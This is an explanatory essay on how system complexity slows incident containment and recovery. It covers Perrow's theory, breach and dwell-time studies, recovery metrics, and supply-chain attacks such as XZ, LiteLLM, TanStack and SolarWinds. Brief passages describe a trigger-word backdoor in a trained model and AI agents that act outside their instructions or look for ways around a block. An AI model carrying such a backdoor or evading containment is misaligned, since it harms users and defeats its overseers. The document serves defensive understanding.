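# How system complexity affects incident containment and recovery in AI and software systems

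## What an incident is, and what makes a system complex

Incident response is the work of finding out what went wrong in a computer system, stopping the damage, removing the cause and putting the system back into service. An incident is an event that harms a system, its users or third parties and needs a response. It can begin with an attacker, an ordinary fault or, now that AI models operate software on people's behalf, a model doing something nobody asked it to do. Many incidents involve a compromise, a state in which some part of the system (code, an account, a machine, data, a model) no longer does only what its owner intends, because someone or something has altered it or taken it over. How hard an incident is to deal with depends a good deal on the system. Responders have a fair chance of examining everything that matters on a single office computer, but not in a large company's network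 or inside a trained AI model.

### The steps of a response

A hypothetical company sells bicycle parts and runs three servers, one for its website, one for files and one for customer orders. To prepare for incidents, its only administrator keeps a list of machines and accounts, backs up each server every evening and has the servers record every login.

One Monday the administrator reads those records and sees that the bookkeeper's account was used to open the file server at 3 a.m. on Friday, from a country where the company has no staff. The bookkeeper was asleep, so somebody else has the password. Discovering the compromise is called detection, and the time between the start of a compromise and its detection, here a little over three days, is called the dwell time. The records also show that the account was used to open the order server on Saturday but not to access the website.

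The next step is containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading or doing further harm. The administrator disables the account and unplugs the two affected servers. Eradication means removing every foothold, altered file and stolen credential (a password, key or token that grants access). On the file server, the administrator finds and deletes a second account that the intruder created, then changes every password that either machine held. Recovery means returning the systems to service in a state the owners have reason to trust. The administrator restores both servers from Thursday evening's backup, which is a known-good state because it predates the first bad login. Someone has to re-enter the weekend's orders by hand. In the review afterwards, the company works out how the password leaked and starts requiring a code from a phone at each login.

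If the company instead has 3,000 servers, nobody has a complete list of them, because teams create and delete servers every day. A login from abroad at 3 a.m. doesn't stand out when staff work in twenty countries and automated programs log in at all hours. The number of server pairs an intruder could move between rises from three to about 4.5 million. Most of those pairs have no useful connection, but responders have to know which ones do. The payroll program may run under the stolen account, in which case disabling the account stops wages from being paid. Backups from different evenings may be inconsistent with each other, or may all have been made after the compromise.

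Size hinders eradication most, because one surviving foothold is enough to let the intruder back in. If every server needs cleaning and each cleaning independently has a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all the servers end up clean is 99.7 percent with three servers and about 5 percent with 3,000.

The 2012 edition of SP 800-61, a widely used guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divided incident response into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), replaced the cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover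 the response itself. Lessons now feed into improvement at every stage instead of only in a review at the end.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the change to slower recovery from incidents. They say that when the older edition appeared, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a response usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, which they believe is because incidents are broad, complex and changeable. They give no figures, so this is the judgement of experienced people and not a measurement. They also say that working out how far an incident reaches is among the hardest parts of the job, and warn that a superficial search can leave the incident running indefinitely on machines nobody checked. They accept that if a highly sophisticated intruder's methods remain partly unknown, the owners may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system.

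### Complexity, coupling and opacity

Complexity is the number of parts in a system and of the interactions among them, especially unplanned ones. Size alone does not make a system complex, since three thousand identical servers that never exchange messages are not much more complex than one. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the Atlantic Council, calls a system complicated if it is hard to understand but finite and deterministic, and complex if it is in some basic way unknowable. This distinction is less clear for software. A program with 300 on/off settings is finite, but the settings allow about 10^90 combinations, of which only a tiny fraction will ever be tested.

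Coupling is how much, and how fast, a change or failure in one part of a system affects other parts. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, stresses that a tightly coupled process, once started, has to finish within a certain period. A loosely coupled system has slack, so people can absorb a failure or work around it.

Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately or together, as in three examples from the sociologist Charles Perrow. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so engineers can fully understand the failure of one part and still be unable to keep it from causing others to fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is both complex and tightly coupled.

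Opacity is the difficulty of telling from inspection what a system will do, or why it did something. Complex systems are often opaque, but a small system can be too, such as a program whose owner has lost the source code. During an incident, complexity mostly increases how much responders have to search, coupling shortens the time they have for containment, and opacity makes it harder to justify trusting the system afterwards.

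### Perrow's argument and the replies to it

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), summarizes the argument. People never design, build or run a system perfectly. Equipment, procedures and operators all fail, so engineers add safeguards against the failures they can foresee. In a complex system, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way nobody foresaw, defeat the safeguards and baffle the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone understands them. Such accidents may be very rare, but Perrow calls them normal because they follow from the structure of the system and can happen even if no one makes a serious mistake.

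At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could have handled any one of them alone. Their instrument readings were correct but misleading, and they made things worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have melted if a newcomer had not recognized the problem about two hours into the accident. The accident was in large part a failed response, because the operators took the prescribed containment step while misunderstanding the state of the system.

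Perrow also saw a dilemma over who should make decisions. He argued that tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, while complexity requires local control, because only the people closest to an unusual failure can make sense of it. He doubted that an organisation could do both. He advised abandoning, sharply cutting back or completely redesigning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

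Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and others answered with counterexamples. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including US air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which did dangerous work with few accidents. They attributed this to technical expertise, a high priority on safety, constant learning, spare people and equipment, and front-line staff's authority to act.

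Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought both sides had misdescribed the systems. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the airspace into sectors with few, controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that staff in these organisations had nearly full knowledge of the technology, so the organisations' good safety does not refute a theory about systems that nobody fully understands.

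Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow's ranking of industries does not match their accident records. His most dangerous category includes nuclear weapons and airliners, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident when they wrote, and airliners very rarely crash. His safest category includes manufacturing, yet refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. This last example is wrong, because Perrow lists chemical plants separately, among the dangerous systems. But they also quote his admission that he may have inferred how coupled some systems were from how often they failed, which would make the ranking circular.

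The stronger point in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) is that engineers usually choose how complex and how coupled a design will be. Perrow considered mainly one remedy, redundancy, and he was right that spare parts and extra alarms add complexity. Other remedies reduce it, such as removing a hazard or separating parts that need not interact. Some remedies also don't require foresight. The paper observes that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having predicted every way it might sink. Backups serve the same purpose for a company's servers.

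One of Leveson's examples applies closely to containment. The lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing, and the rule works because there is little other traffic around the ship, so aborting is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly into the path of a departing aircraft. Similarly, a junior administrator can safely unplug a server that nothing else depends on, but unplugging one that handles logins for the whole company can cause a second incident.

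The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests. Perrow wrote that air traffic control had become less tightly coupled over time, and Leveson accepts that complexity and coupling raise risk. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether owners will pay for designs that are slower or less efficient. Leveson has the better case on whether accidents are inevitable. But during an incident, responders have to work with the coupling the designers left them, so their situation is much closer to the one Perrow described.

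### When someone is looking for the weak point

Perrow thought system accidents were rare because many things have to combine in just the right way, but an attacker can combine them on purpose. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) distinguished inadvertent incidents, which strike at random, from attacks, in which an adversary picks the target. He worried most that firms were connecting well-tested industrial control systems to ordinary office software, for accounting and other business reasons, so a flaw in the office software could expose the machinery. One expert guessed that roughly 100 people in the United States understood both kinds of system.

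"The worst enemy of security is complexity," the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *A Plea for Simplicity* (1999). Every added option, function, interface and interaction makes a system harder to analyse, and Schneier held that analysis is the only way to judge security. Testers can confirm that a program does what it should, but not that nobody will find a way to misuse it. A flaw in one system can also endanger another. For example, a faulty printer driver could compromise the whole Windows NT operating system.

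The essay offers reasoning and examples but no measurements, and researchers have since tested the principle. Schneier overstated his case when he wrote that no amount of pre-release testing can ever uncover a security flaw. Automated testing now uncovers flaws routinely, though it cannot show that none remain. The essay also advises firms to outsource their security, and Schneier was an officer of a company that sold managed security. These problems do not undermine the core argument, which also applies to incident response. Responders have to quickly do the analysis that was too expensive to do beforehand, perhaps while the intruder is still changing the system.

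### What a trained model adds

In ordinary software, a person or, often now, an AI wrote every line, and a responder with access to the code can read it. The program that runs a large language model, by contrast, is fairly short and contains almost none of the model's behaviour. That behaviour lies in the weights, billions of numbers set during training. The model produces an output, and an algorithm calculates how far it is from the desired result and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap. This repeats an enormous number of times. No one writes a rule for when to grant a refund or delete a file. Any rule the model learns is spread across many weights, which also affect much of its other behaviour.

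Suppose the bicycle company finds that its refund system pays anyone whose message contains the word "marigold". This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and both ordinary code and trained models can contain one. If the system is an ordinary program, the administrator can search the code for the word, remove the faulty line and see who added it. A trained model may have no such line, and searching its weights for the word may find nothing. The company can train the model further until "marigold" stops working, but it cannot tell by inspecting the weights whether the behaviour is gone or only harder to trigger, or whether another word has the same effect.

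Models are easier to handle in one respect, because a file of weights is simple to copy and a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, will show whether anyone has altered it since its release. The checksum gives no information about what training put into the weights.

### Attackers, faults and AI agents

An intruder, a fault or an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account) could delete a customer database, and the right response depends on the cause.

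When responders close one account, an attacker may react by switching to another or erasing the logs. Responders are therefore tempted to learn the full extent of the break-in before they act, but Nelson and colleagues warn that the longer responders watch, the more systems the attacker may reach.

Unlike an attacker, a fault does not hide or adapt, but restoring the last saved version may restore the fault too. There may also be no broken part to replace. Leveson and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, and these signals were expected. The software treated them as touchdown and shut off the engines too early, and the craft crashed. Every component had worked as specified, but the designers had missed the interaction between the legs and the software. Incidents without an attacker may well be the majority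 in some fields. In a discussion of industrial control systems, Perrow cites an estimate that 70 percent of cybersecurity incidents are inadvertent. He also says that companies never announce about 80 percent of breaches, so any such figure is based on limited data.

An AI agent that acts outside its instructions does not fit neatly into the category of either a fault or an intrusion. It usually has no need to break in, because its owner gave it working credentials. NIST's definition of an incident, taken from US law, can cover this case because a violation of security or acceptable-use policy is enough, but all seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give involve an attacker. Revoking the agent's access may contain the damage, but it does not change the model's weights, which every other copy shares, so those copies may do the same thing when given a similar task. Some agents will only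 repeat the error, like a fault, while others may look for a way around the block, as an intruder would. Responders cannot safely assume at the outset that an agent will only repeat the error.

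## Does complexity slow response? What the measurements show

Researchers have tested Schneier's principle, that complexity is the worst enemy of security, mainly on how often organisations suffer breaches and much less on how quickly they respond and recover, because data on breaches is easier to get. US hospitals have to report large breaches of patient data to the government, so anyone can count them, but companies mostly keep their recovery times private.

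### How often complex organisations suffer breaches

Hüseyin Tanriverdi, Juhee Kwon and Ghiyoung Im studied 445 American hospital groups from 2009 to 2017 and published the results in *MIS Quarterly* in 2025. They distinguish complicatedness, where many parts exchange information in structured ways, from complexity, where the exchanges are ad hoc. A group is complicated if, for example, it offers many kinds of medical service, runs many kinds of health software or leaves strategic decisions to its member hospitals. It is complex if its hospitals refer patients to one another in many different ways and staff send the records by whatever route they have found. Their earlier version, *Data Breaches in Multihospital Systems* (2020), also considered links to outside systems, such as the exchanges through which separate health providers share records.

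Complicatedness contributed most to breaches, and ad hoc exchanges made its effect worse. The groups with the widest variety of referrals were 29 percent more likely than average to suffer a breach, according to *'Good Complexity' Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*, a summary from Tanriverdi's business school, Texas McCombs. The researchers estimate that shared data platforms, which convert records to common formats and pass them through one controlled system, would cut breaches by up to 47 percent in the most complicated groups. The estimate comes from past data, not an experiment, and the groups that paid for a platform may have been better run in other ways. Still, a platform is an extra component with its own dependencies, so the finding suggests that counting parts is a poor way to measure complexity.

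The same issue of the journal carried a study of 5,072 US public firms from 2004 to 2021, and an essay that presents both studies as applications of Schneier's principle. Firms that made more mergers and acquisitions had more data breaches. The increase was larger when the buyer and target were in different lines of business, as one would expect if joining unlike systems creates unplanned interactions. But heavily publicised deals also led to more breaches than quiet ones, and publicity changes what attackers know about a firm without changing its network. Buying a more vulnerable target led to fewer breaches than buying a less vulnerable one, which is the opposite of what one would expect if buyers simply inherited weak systems.

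Hospital mergers raise the same doubt. *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in breaches at merging hospitals with the change over the same period at hospitals outside the merger window. In the two years around a merger, breaches at targets, buyers and sellers more than doubled. The probability of a breach rose from 3 percent to 6 percent, according to HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Data Breach Risk Doubles in 2-Year Window Around M&As*. But the window opens a year before the deal closes, and hacking and insider misconduct rose when hospitals announced a merger, which is usually before the two IT departments have connected anything. Some of the increase therefore probably comes from attackers noticing the hospital, or from unsettled employees, rather than from a more complex system.

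Size is a harder confounder to remove. If ten hospitals with unconnected networks each have an independent 3 percent chance of a breach, the group has a 26 percent chance of at least one. Researchers can adjust for size, but large organisations with simple systems are rare, so there are few cases to compare.

All these studies measure whether, or how often, breaches happened, which doesn't show how quickly organisations recovered from them. A hospital group could have twice as many breaches as another and recover from each one just as fast, or faster, because its staff have had more practice.

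### How long responders take

Incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services took 72 percent longer to mitigate, on average, than those in its other cloud services, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of response times. The study used Microsoft's internal records of hundreds of thousands of incidents in the AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, and an equal number from the other services. Most were faults, not attacks. Time to mitigate ends when engineers stop the harm to customers, often before they have repaired the underlying defect. Code bugs caused 21.5 percent of the serious AI incidents, but engineers mitigated only 7.6 percent of the serious AI incidents by changing code. Microsoft keeps the real durations secret, so the paper gives the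 averages in arbitrary units, 1.12 for the AI services and 0.65 for the others.

The AI incidents took longer at every level of severity, for every type of fix, and whether a person or an automated monitor had raised the alarm, so a different mix of incidents cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues partly blame the difficulty of diagnosis. Bad output, such as gibberish, may come from a faulty graphics processor, a wrong setting, a code defect or a customer's misuse.

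But the AI services were also young. Nearly half (45.9 percent) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. People, rather than monitors, first reported 38.3 percent of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of incidents in other services, and 11 percent of the monitors' alarms were false, compared with 3.8 percent in other services. A new but simple service might have had the same problems. The study compares two classes of service but doesn't measure the complexity of either, so it supports a link between complexity and slow response only indirectly. It also shows that duration depends on priorities as well as difficulty, since the least severe AI incidents stayed open longest because engineers left them until later.

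Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, studied how individual incident responses unfolded. They interviewed eight engineers about 15 incidents and analysed another 15 from published reports. They went through 584 reports to find those 15 because most companies describe the cause and the fix but leave out the investigation.

Four features of a system's architecture made investigation harder. When software runs in several layers, engineers may not know which layer has the problem. When a system behaves differently from one run to the next, they cannot reliably reproduce the fault. A component that depends on many others can fail because of any of them. And software that automatically moves work away from failed machines can leave the system in a state nobody has seen before. In one incident, a brief network outage caused such software to rearrange a database cluster in a way the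 applications could not handle. Users had degraded service for 24 hours and 11 minutes, and engineers had to reconcile more than 900 database writes by hand.

That incident also illustrates their observation that fixing the original fault does not always undo the failures it set off. *Normal Accidents* suggests that we should expect this in a tightly coupled system. *AID* (2021), a study of dependencies in cloud systems, found a similar problem at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, where dependencies slowed recovery from three outages. After one power failure, Amazon's database and load-balancing services restarted quickly but could not fully recover because both needed a storage service that was still down. The disruption lasted for days in two regions.

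These cases show how complexity can slow a response, but not how much it usually does. The engineers in Sillito and Kutomi's study tended to recall memorable incidents, companies tend to publish significant ones, and there is no comparison group of simple systems.

A 2020 survey for IBM provides weak evidence of a link between complexity and poorer incident response. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, polled 3,400 IT and security professionals, according to Computer Weekly's *Complex security estates hinder incident response*. Security Magazine (2020) reported that respondents whose organisations used more than 50 security tools rated their ability to detect an attack at 5.83 out of 10, compared with 6.66 for the rest, and their ability to respond to one at 5.95, compared with 6.72. It also reported that a typical incident required coordination across about 19 tools.

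The number of tools is a reasonable measure of how complex the responders' own equipment is, but a poor measure of the complexity of the system they are defending. The scores are also self-ratings, not timed responses like those in the exercises described in a later section. A team with more tools may rate itself lower because it is more aware of what it misses, or a firm may buy more tools after handling an attack badly. IBM, which sells security software, recommended platforms that connect the tools. That may be good advice, but a correlation between two answers on a questionnaire does not establish it.

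### What the latest dwell times can show

Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, publishes dwell times each year from the intrusions it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage cases, and also for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

The longer trend does not suggest that complexity is the main influence on dwell time. The median has fallen since 2015, when it was 146 days according to the news site Fixed Intel, yet corporate networks have hardly become simpler. Detection has improved, but attackers have also changed. Ransomware gangs reveal themselves with a ransom note, so more ransomware shortens the median even if defenders are no better at finding intruders.

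Opacity had a clearer effect in 2025. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to intruders who stayed hidden for long periods, often in routers and other devices at the edge of the network, which usually cannot run the monitoring software that firms install on servers and laptops. Kutscher reports dwell times of nearly 400 days for BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used on such devices. A router is fairly simple compared with a corporate network, but intruders went unnoticed there because firms could not see what was running on it.

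Better detection can make these figures look worse. An intrusion enters the statistics only when somebody finds it, so a company that first checks its routers and finds a year-old backdoor pushes the median up. In 2025, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases, up from 43 percent, and the median dwell time also rose that year. Large, complex organisations often have the best security teams, and some of their long recorded dwell times may be due to more thorough searching. They also attract spies, who try hard to stay hidden. Mandiant's figures cover only the intrusions it was asked to investigate, which may not be representative of all intrusions.

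IBM's annual study covers more of the response, measuring the time to both identify and contain a breach. The 2026 edition examined 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 and found a mean of 247 days, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). That was 2.5 percent longer than the year before and ended five years of improvement. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) divides the total into 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it.

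The only figure in the study that bears on complexity is for breaches of data stored in several locations, which took 256 days, nine more than the overall mean. That mean includes these breaches, so the gap to data kept in a single place could be larger. However, firms that store data in several places also tend to be bigger, which may explain some of the difference. Baker Donelson suggests that the general slowdown reflects increasingly complex attacks. That may be true, but it concerns the attackers' methods rather than the complexity of the systems they attacked.

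IBM reports a mean of 183 days to identify a breach, while Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days. These figures describe nearly the same interval, yet IBM's is 13 times Mandiant's. The two organisations draw on different cases and collect their data differently, and the use of a mean in one and a median in the other is probably just as important.

### Why average recovery time is a poor yardstick

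Many companies judge their incident response by mean time to recovery, or MTTR, the average duration of their incidents. Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year, lasting 12, 18, 25, 30, 40, 50, 65, 90, 150 and 1,440 minutes. The mean is 192 minutes, longer than nine of the ten incidents, because the day-long incident accounts for three quarters of the downtime. The median is 45 minutes.

The next year, the team handles the nine shorter incidents in half the time, but the longest one lasts two days. The median falls to 22.5 minutes and the mean rises to 312. A manager who looks only at the mean will conclude that the response has become much worse, even though the team handled nine of the ten incidents faster.

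In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, Štěpán Davidovič tested how reliably the mean duration of incidents shows a real improvement. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the job of keeping online services running.) Davidovič repeatedly simulated two random sets of incidents with realistic durations, shortened every incident in one set by 10 percent, and compared the two means. The mean did not reliably reveal the improvement, and it could also appear to improve when nothing had changed. The median and the 95th percentile did little better.

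*Measuring Incident Duration*, by jabenninghoff, reports a similar simulation based on one of the companies in Davidovič's report, where half the incidents ended within about 70 minutes but 5 percent lasted more than nine hours. It used the geometric mean, which gives very long incidents less weight, and counted a success only when the improvement was statistically significant.

| True reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Simulations that detected it |
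|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years of records, 40 before a change and 40 after, to confirm a 10 percent improvement. It could confirm a 50 percent improvement within two years.

The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of incident reports, shows the same lopsided pattern in practice. By March 2022 it held 1,856 reports from 610 organisations (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*). InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* reports that organisations ended the visible disruption within two hours in 53 percent of the incidents. A minority lasted far longer. The collection later grew to nearly 10,000 reports, and Verica announced that its researchers had found no relationship between an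 incident's duration and its severity. Companies chose to make these incidents public, and the recorded duration ends when customers stop noticing the problem, so the reports provide little evidence about eradication or about work that continues out of customers' sight.

De Vesine and Luck, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, warn that targets based on the mean also create perverse incentives. For example, a team can lower its MTTR by opening a ticket for every trivial glitch and closing it a minute later. Nash would prefer that companies record how many people, teams and tools each incident required. These counts may be more useful than duration for research on complexity, since they show directly how widely responders had to search and coordinate.

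The case against MTTR is strongest when a single company uses it to track its own progress. Jabenninghoff argues that durations remain useful for comparing many organisations, because 80 companies can collect as much data in one year as one company could in 80. A study of complexity would need to make that kind of comparison. Chance is also not a serious problem for Chen and colleagues, who averaged over hundreds of thousands of incidents. But the AI services they studied differed from the others in age and monitoring as well as in complexity, which weakens their result.

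The code-hosting company GitLab still uses the name MTTR, but its *Incident Metrics* defines it as the median over the past 30 days. Using the median prevents a few very long incidents from dominating the result, but it also hides those incidents, where complexity may matter most. Brooker (2026) suggests that recovery times have such long tails partly because engineers have reliable remedies for simple failures, such as the loss of one machine, but not for the failures behind long outages. If so, a complex system could have the same median recovery time as a simple one but occasionally be down for a week.

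Those long outages affect customers more than either average suggests. Brooker shows that the gap between the mean duration and what customers experience grows with the variance of the durations divided by their mean. In the first year of the example, the mean incident lasts just over three hours, but a customer who arrives at a random moment of downtime encounters an outage that lasts an average of about 18 hours in total.

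A better test would compare simple and complex systems of similar size and age by the share of their incidents that last longer than, say, a day. Such incidents are rare, so researchers would have to pool records from many companies. They would also need to measure each system's structure, for example by its propagation cost, which estimates how far a change in one part can spread (explained in a later section).

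## Finding malicious code in a large codebase

Getting the source code, the text that programmers write, from a router's maker would only partly help a company that cannot see what runs on its routers. A computer runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source, usually together with packages that other people wrote. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the source still has to verify that the binary came from that source and nothing else.

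A large codebase is hard even to read in full. The Linux kernel has roughly 40 million lines of code. At 300 lines an hour, one careful reviewer would need about 133,000 hours, or 70 working years. AI models read far faster, but they would also have to check the packages the project depends on and the tools that turn source into a binary, because an attacker can hide malicious code in those as well as in the project's own files.

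### A trusted maintainer: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system. In 2024 one of its maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan and had spent more than two years earning that position, added a backdoor to it. The backdoor let anyone with a certain key run commands on a server through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. SSH does not itself use XZ, but Debian and some other versions of Linux had modified SSH to report its status to another system component, which loaded the XZ library. Because the connection was indirect, people reviewing either project had little reason to think about the other.

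Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data. Developers of a compression library have good reasons to keep odd, unreadable files for testing. The rest of the code was only in the release archives, the packaged downloads that Linux distributors use to build their software. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that anyone who looked at the public repository would have seen nothing wrong.

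The backdoored versions of xz came out in late February and on 9 March 2024. On 29 March, about five weeks after the first release, the software engineer Andres Freund announced the backdoor on a security mailing list in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Over the preceding weeks, he had noticed that SSH logins used too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. Freund was measuring the performance of other software at the time, so the discovery owed a lot to luck, and a more efficient backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

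Once people knew that a maintainer was probably responsible, they had to decide what else to distrust. In *Re*, a reply to Freund, Delalande (2024) asked for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel patches involving the same person. In another reply, also titled *Re*, Liguori (2024) advised against trusting even the older XZ archives, because the attacker evidently had the signing key and could have altered them.

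### A package from a public registry

Programmers download most packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Packages depend on other packages, so a project may install hundreds that its developers never chose.

LiteLLM is a Python package that connects programs to AI models from different suppliers. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two versions of it that stole passwords and keys. The company behind LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its release process (*Security Update*, 2026). The attacker uploaded the packages straight to PyPI, the Python package index, so the malicious code never appeared in the public source code. PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes.

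The company FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the owner's account closed the public report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots buried it in spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker very likely controlled the author's accounts, so for some hours users could not rely on the project's own channels to find out whether they were affected.

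Responders first used installation times to work out who might have installed a bad version. LiteLLM told users to suspect any installation between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that had not been pinned to a particular version. The end time allowed a wide margin because the team and PyPI had finished deleting the packages by then, according to Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates*. Users could then check which version a machine had, look for a file that one of the bad versions left behind, and search network records for traffic to the attacker's domains.

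Build machines were harder to check, because many exist for only a few minutes and leave only a log. Volunteers contributed scripts that searched an organisation's build logs for the two version numbers, but these scripts could easily give false reassurance. Their preset time window ended at 12:44 UTC, more than three hours before LiteLLM's did. They also treated a log they could not open, perhaps because someone had deleted it, the same as a log with no match.

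A worm makes the search much larger because it copies itself from victim to victim. The Shai-Hulud worm, which hit npm in September 2025, used stolen publishing credentials to release infected versions of its victims' own packages. On 11 May 2026, a related campaign reached TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript packages. The attacker published malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026). By the next day, the worm had spread to at least 169 packages and 373 versions, according to NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026).

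An outside researcher reported the bad TanStack versions about 20 minutes after they appeared. TanStack admitted, in a review quoted in devtake's *TanStack npm supply chain postmortem*, that it had no alerts on its own releases. Responders could again use installation times to narrow the search, but only if they knew when the bad versions were available. One vendor's advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack*, said that only installations between 19:20 and 19:30 UTC on 12 May could be affected. The date was a day late, so anyone who relied on it would have searched the wrong logs. The ten-minute window also looks too short, given when the researcher reported the versions.

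The malware also made containment harder by trying to delete the user's files if it detected that the stolen tokens had been revoked. Yet the security company Socket advised developers to replace all their credentials immediately, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. Developers who did this while the malware was still running on their machine could have lost their work, but removing the malware first left the attacker with working credentials for longer.

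A victim can need weeks to establish how far a compromise went, even when it is discovered within minutes. Grafana Labs, a monitoring company that the attack reached, finished its internal investigation on 27 May, 16 days after those six minutes. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the incident did not extend beyond the company's GitHub environment, where it keeps its code. Grafana Labs also hired Mandiant to audit its logs independently.

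### The build tools: SolarWinds and Thompson's compiler

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. Intruders first got into its development systems on 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). They later installed a tool called Sunspot on the machines that built Orion. SecurityWeek reports that Sunspot checked every second whether a build was under way. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. Cybersecurity Dive explains that Sunspot restored the original file after the build and had safeguards to keep builds from failing. A failed build would have made the developers look more closely.

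Programmers who read the source before or after a build therefore saw clean code, and SolarWinds signed the compromised program as its own. The intruders went undiscovered for 15 months, until the security firm FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, found the backdoor while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. FireEye exposed the attack in December 2020, and CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the main technical analysis, came out only afterward. According to SC Media, SolarWinds later identified two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, seemed related to the attack.

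Vumetric's *SolarWinds malware was sneaked out of the firm's Orion build environment* (2021) reports that the intruders had removed their malware from the build machines six months before December, so a search of those machines in December would have been too late to find it. By then, as many as 18,000 customers had received the altered updates, though the attackers seem to have been interested in only a few hundred of them.

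Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a harder version of this problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use an older version of the compiler to build each new one. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden behaviours. When it compiled the login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both hidden behaviours to the new version. The compiler would keep adding them to the programs it built even after someone deleted every trace of the change from the source code.

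A fresh build machine would have stopped Sunspot, but it does not help against Thompson's compiler if the owner installs the same compiler on the new machine. The Induc virus of 2009 was a real attack similar to Thompson's. It infected copies of the Delphi programming tools, and programs built with those copies also carried the virus.

### What review, inventories and rebuilds can prove

Code review can show that a change looked harmless to the people who read it. This hinders attackers: Jia Tan needed years to win enough trust to get past it. But reviewing the source code would not have exposed the LiteLLM attack, which left the public source unchanged, or the SolarWinds attack, which altered source files only during a build.

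A software bill of materials lists the components in a program and their versions. Once somebody knows which version of a component is bad, the owner can look up which products contain it. The list doesn't show whether a component is clean. In March 2024, an accurate list would have included the backdoored version of XZ like any other component. A list for the finished product also usually doesn't cover developers' computers and build machines, which is where the LiteLLM and TanStack malware stole credentials.

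Some registries also accept signed provenance, a record of which release process built a package and from what source. Checking for this record could have flagged the malicious LiteLLM versions, since the attacker bypassed the official release process. It did not help with TanStack, because the attacker exploited a misconfiguration in the official process, so the malicious packages carried valid signatures and provenance.

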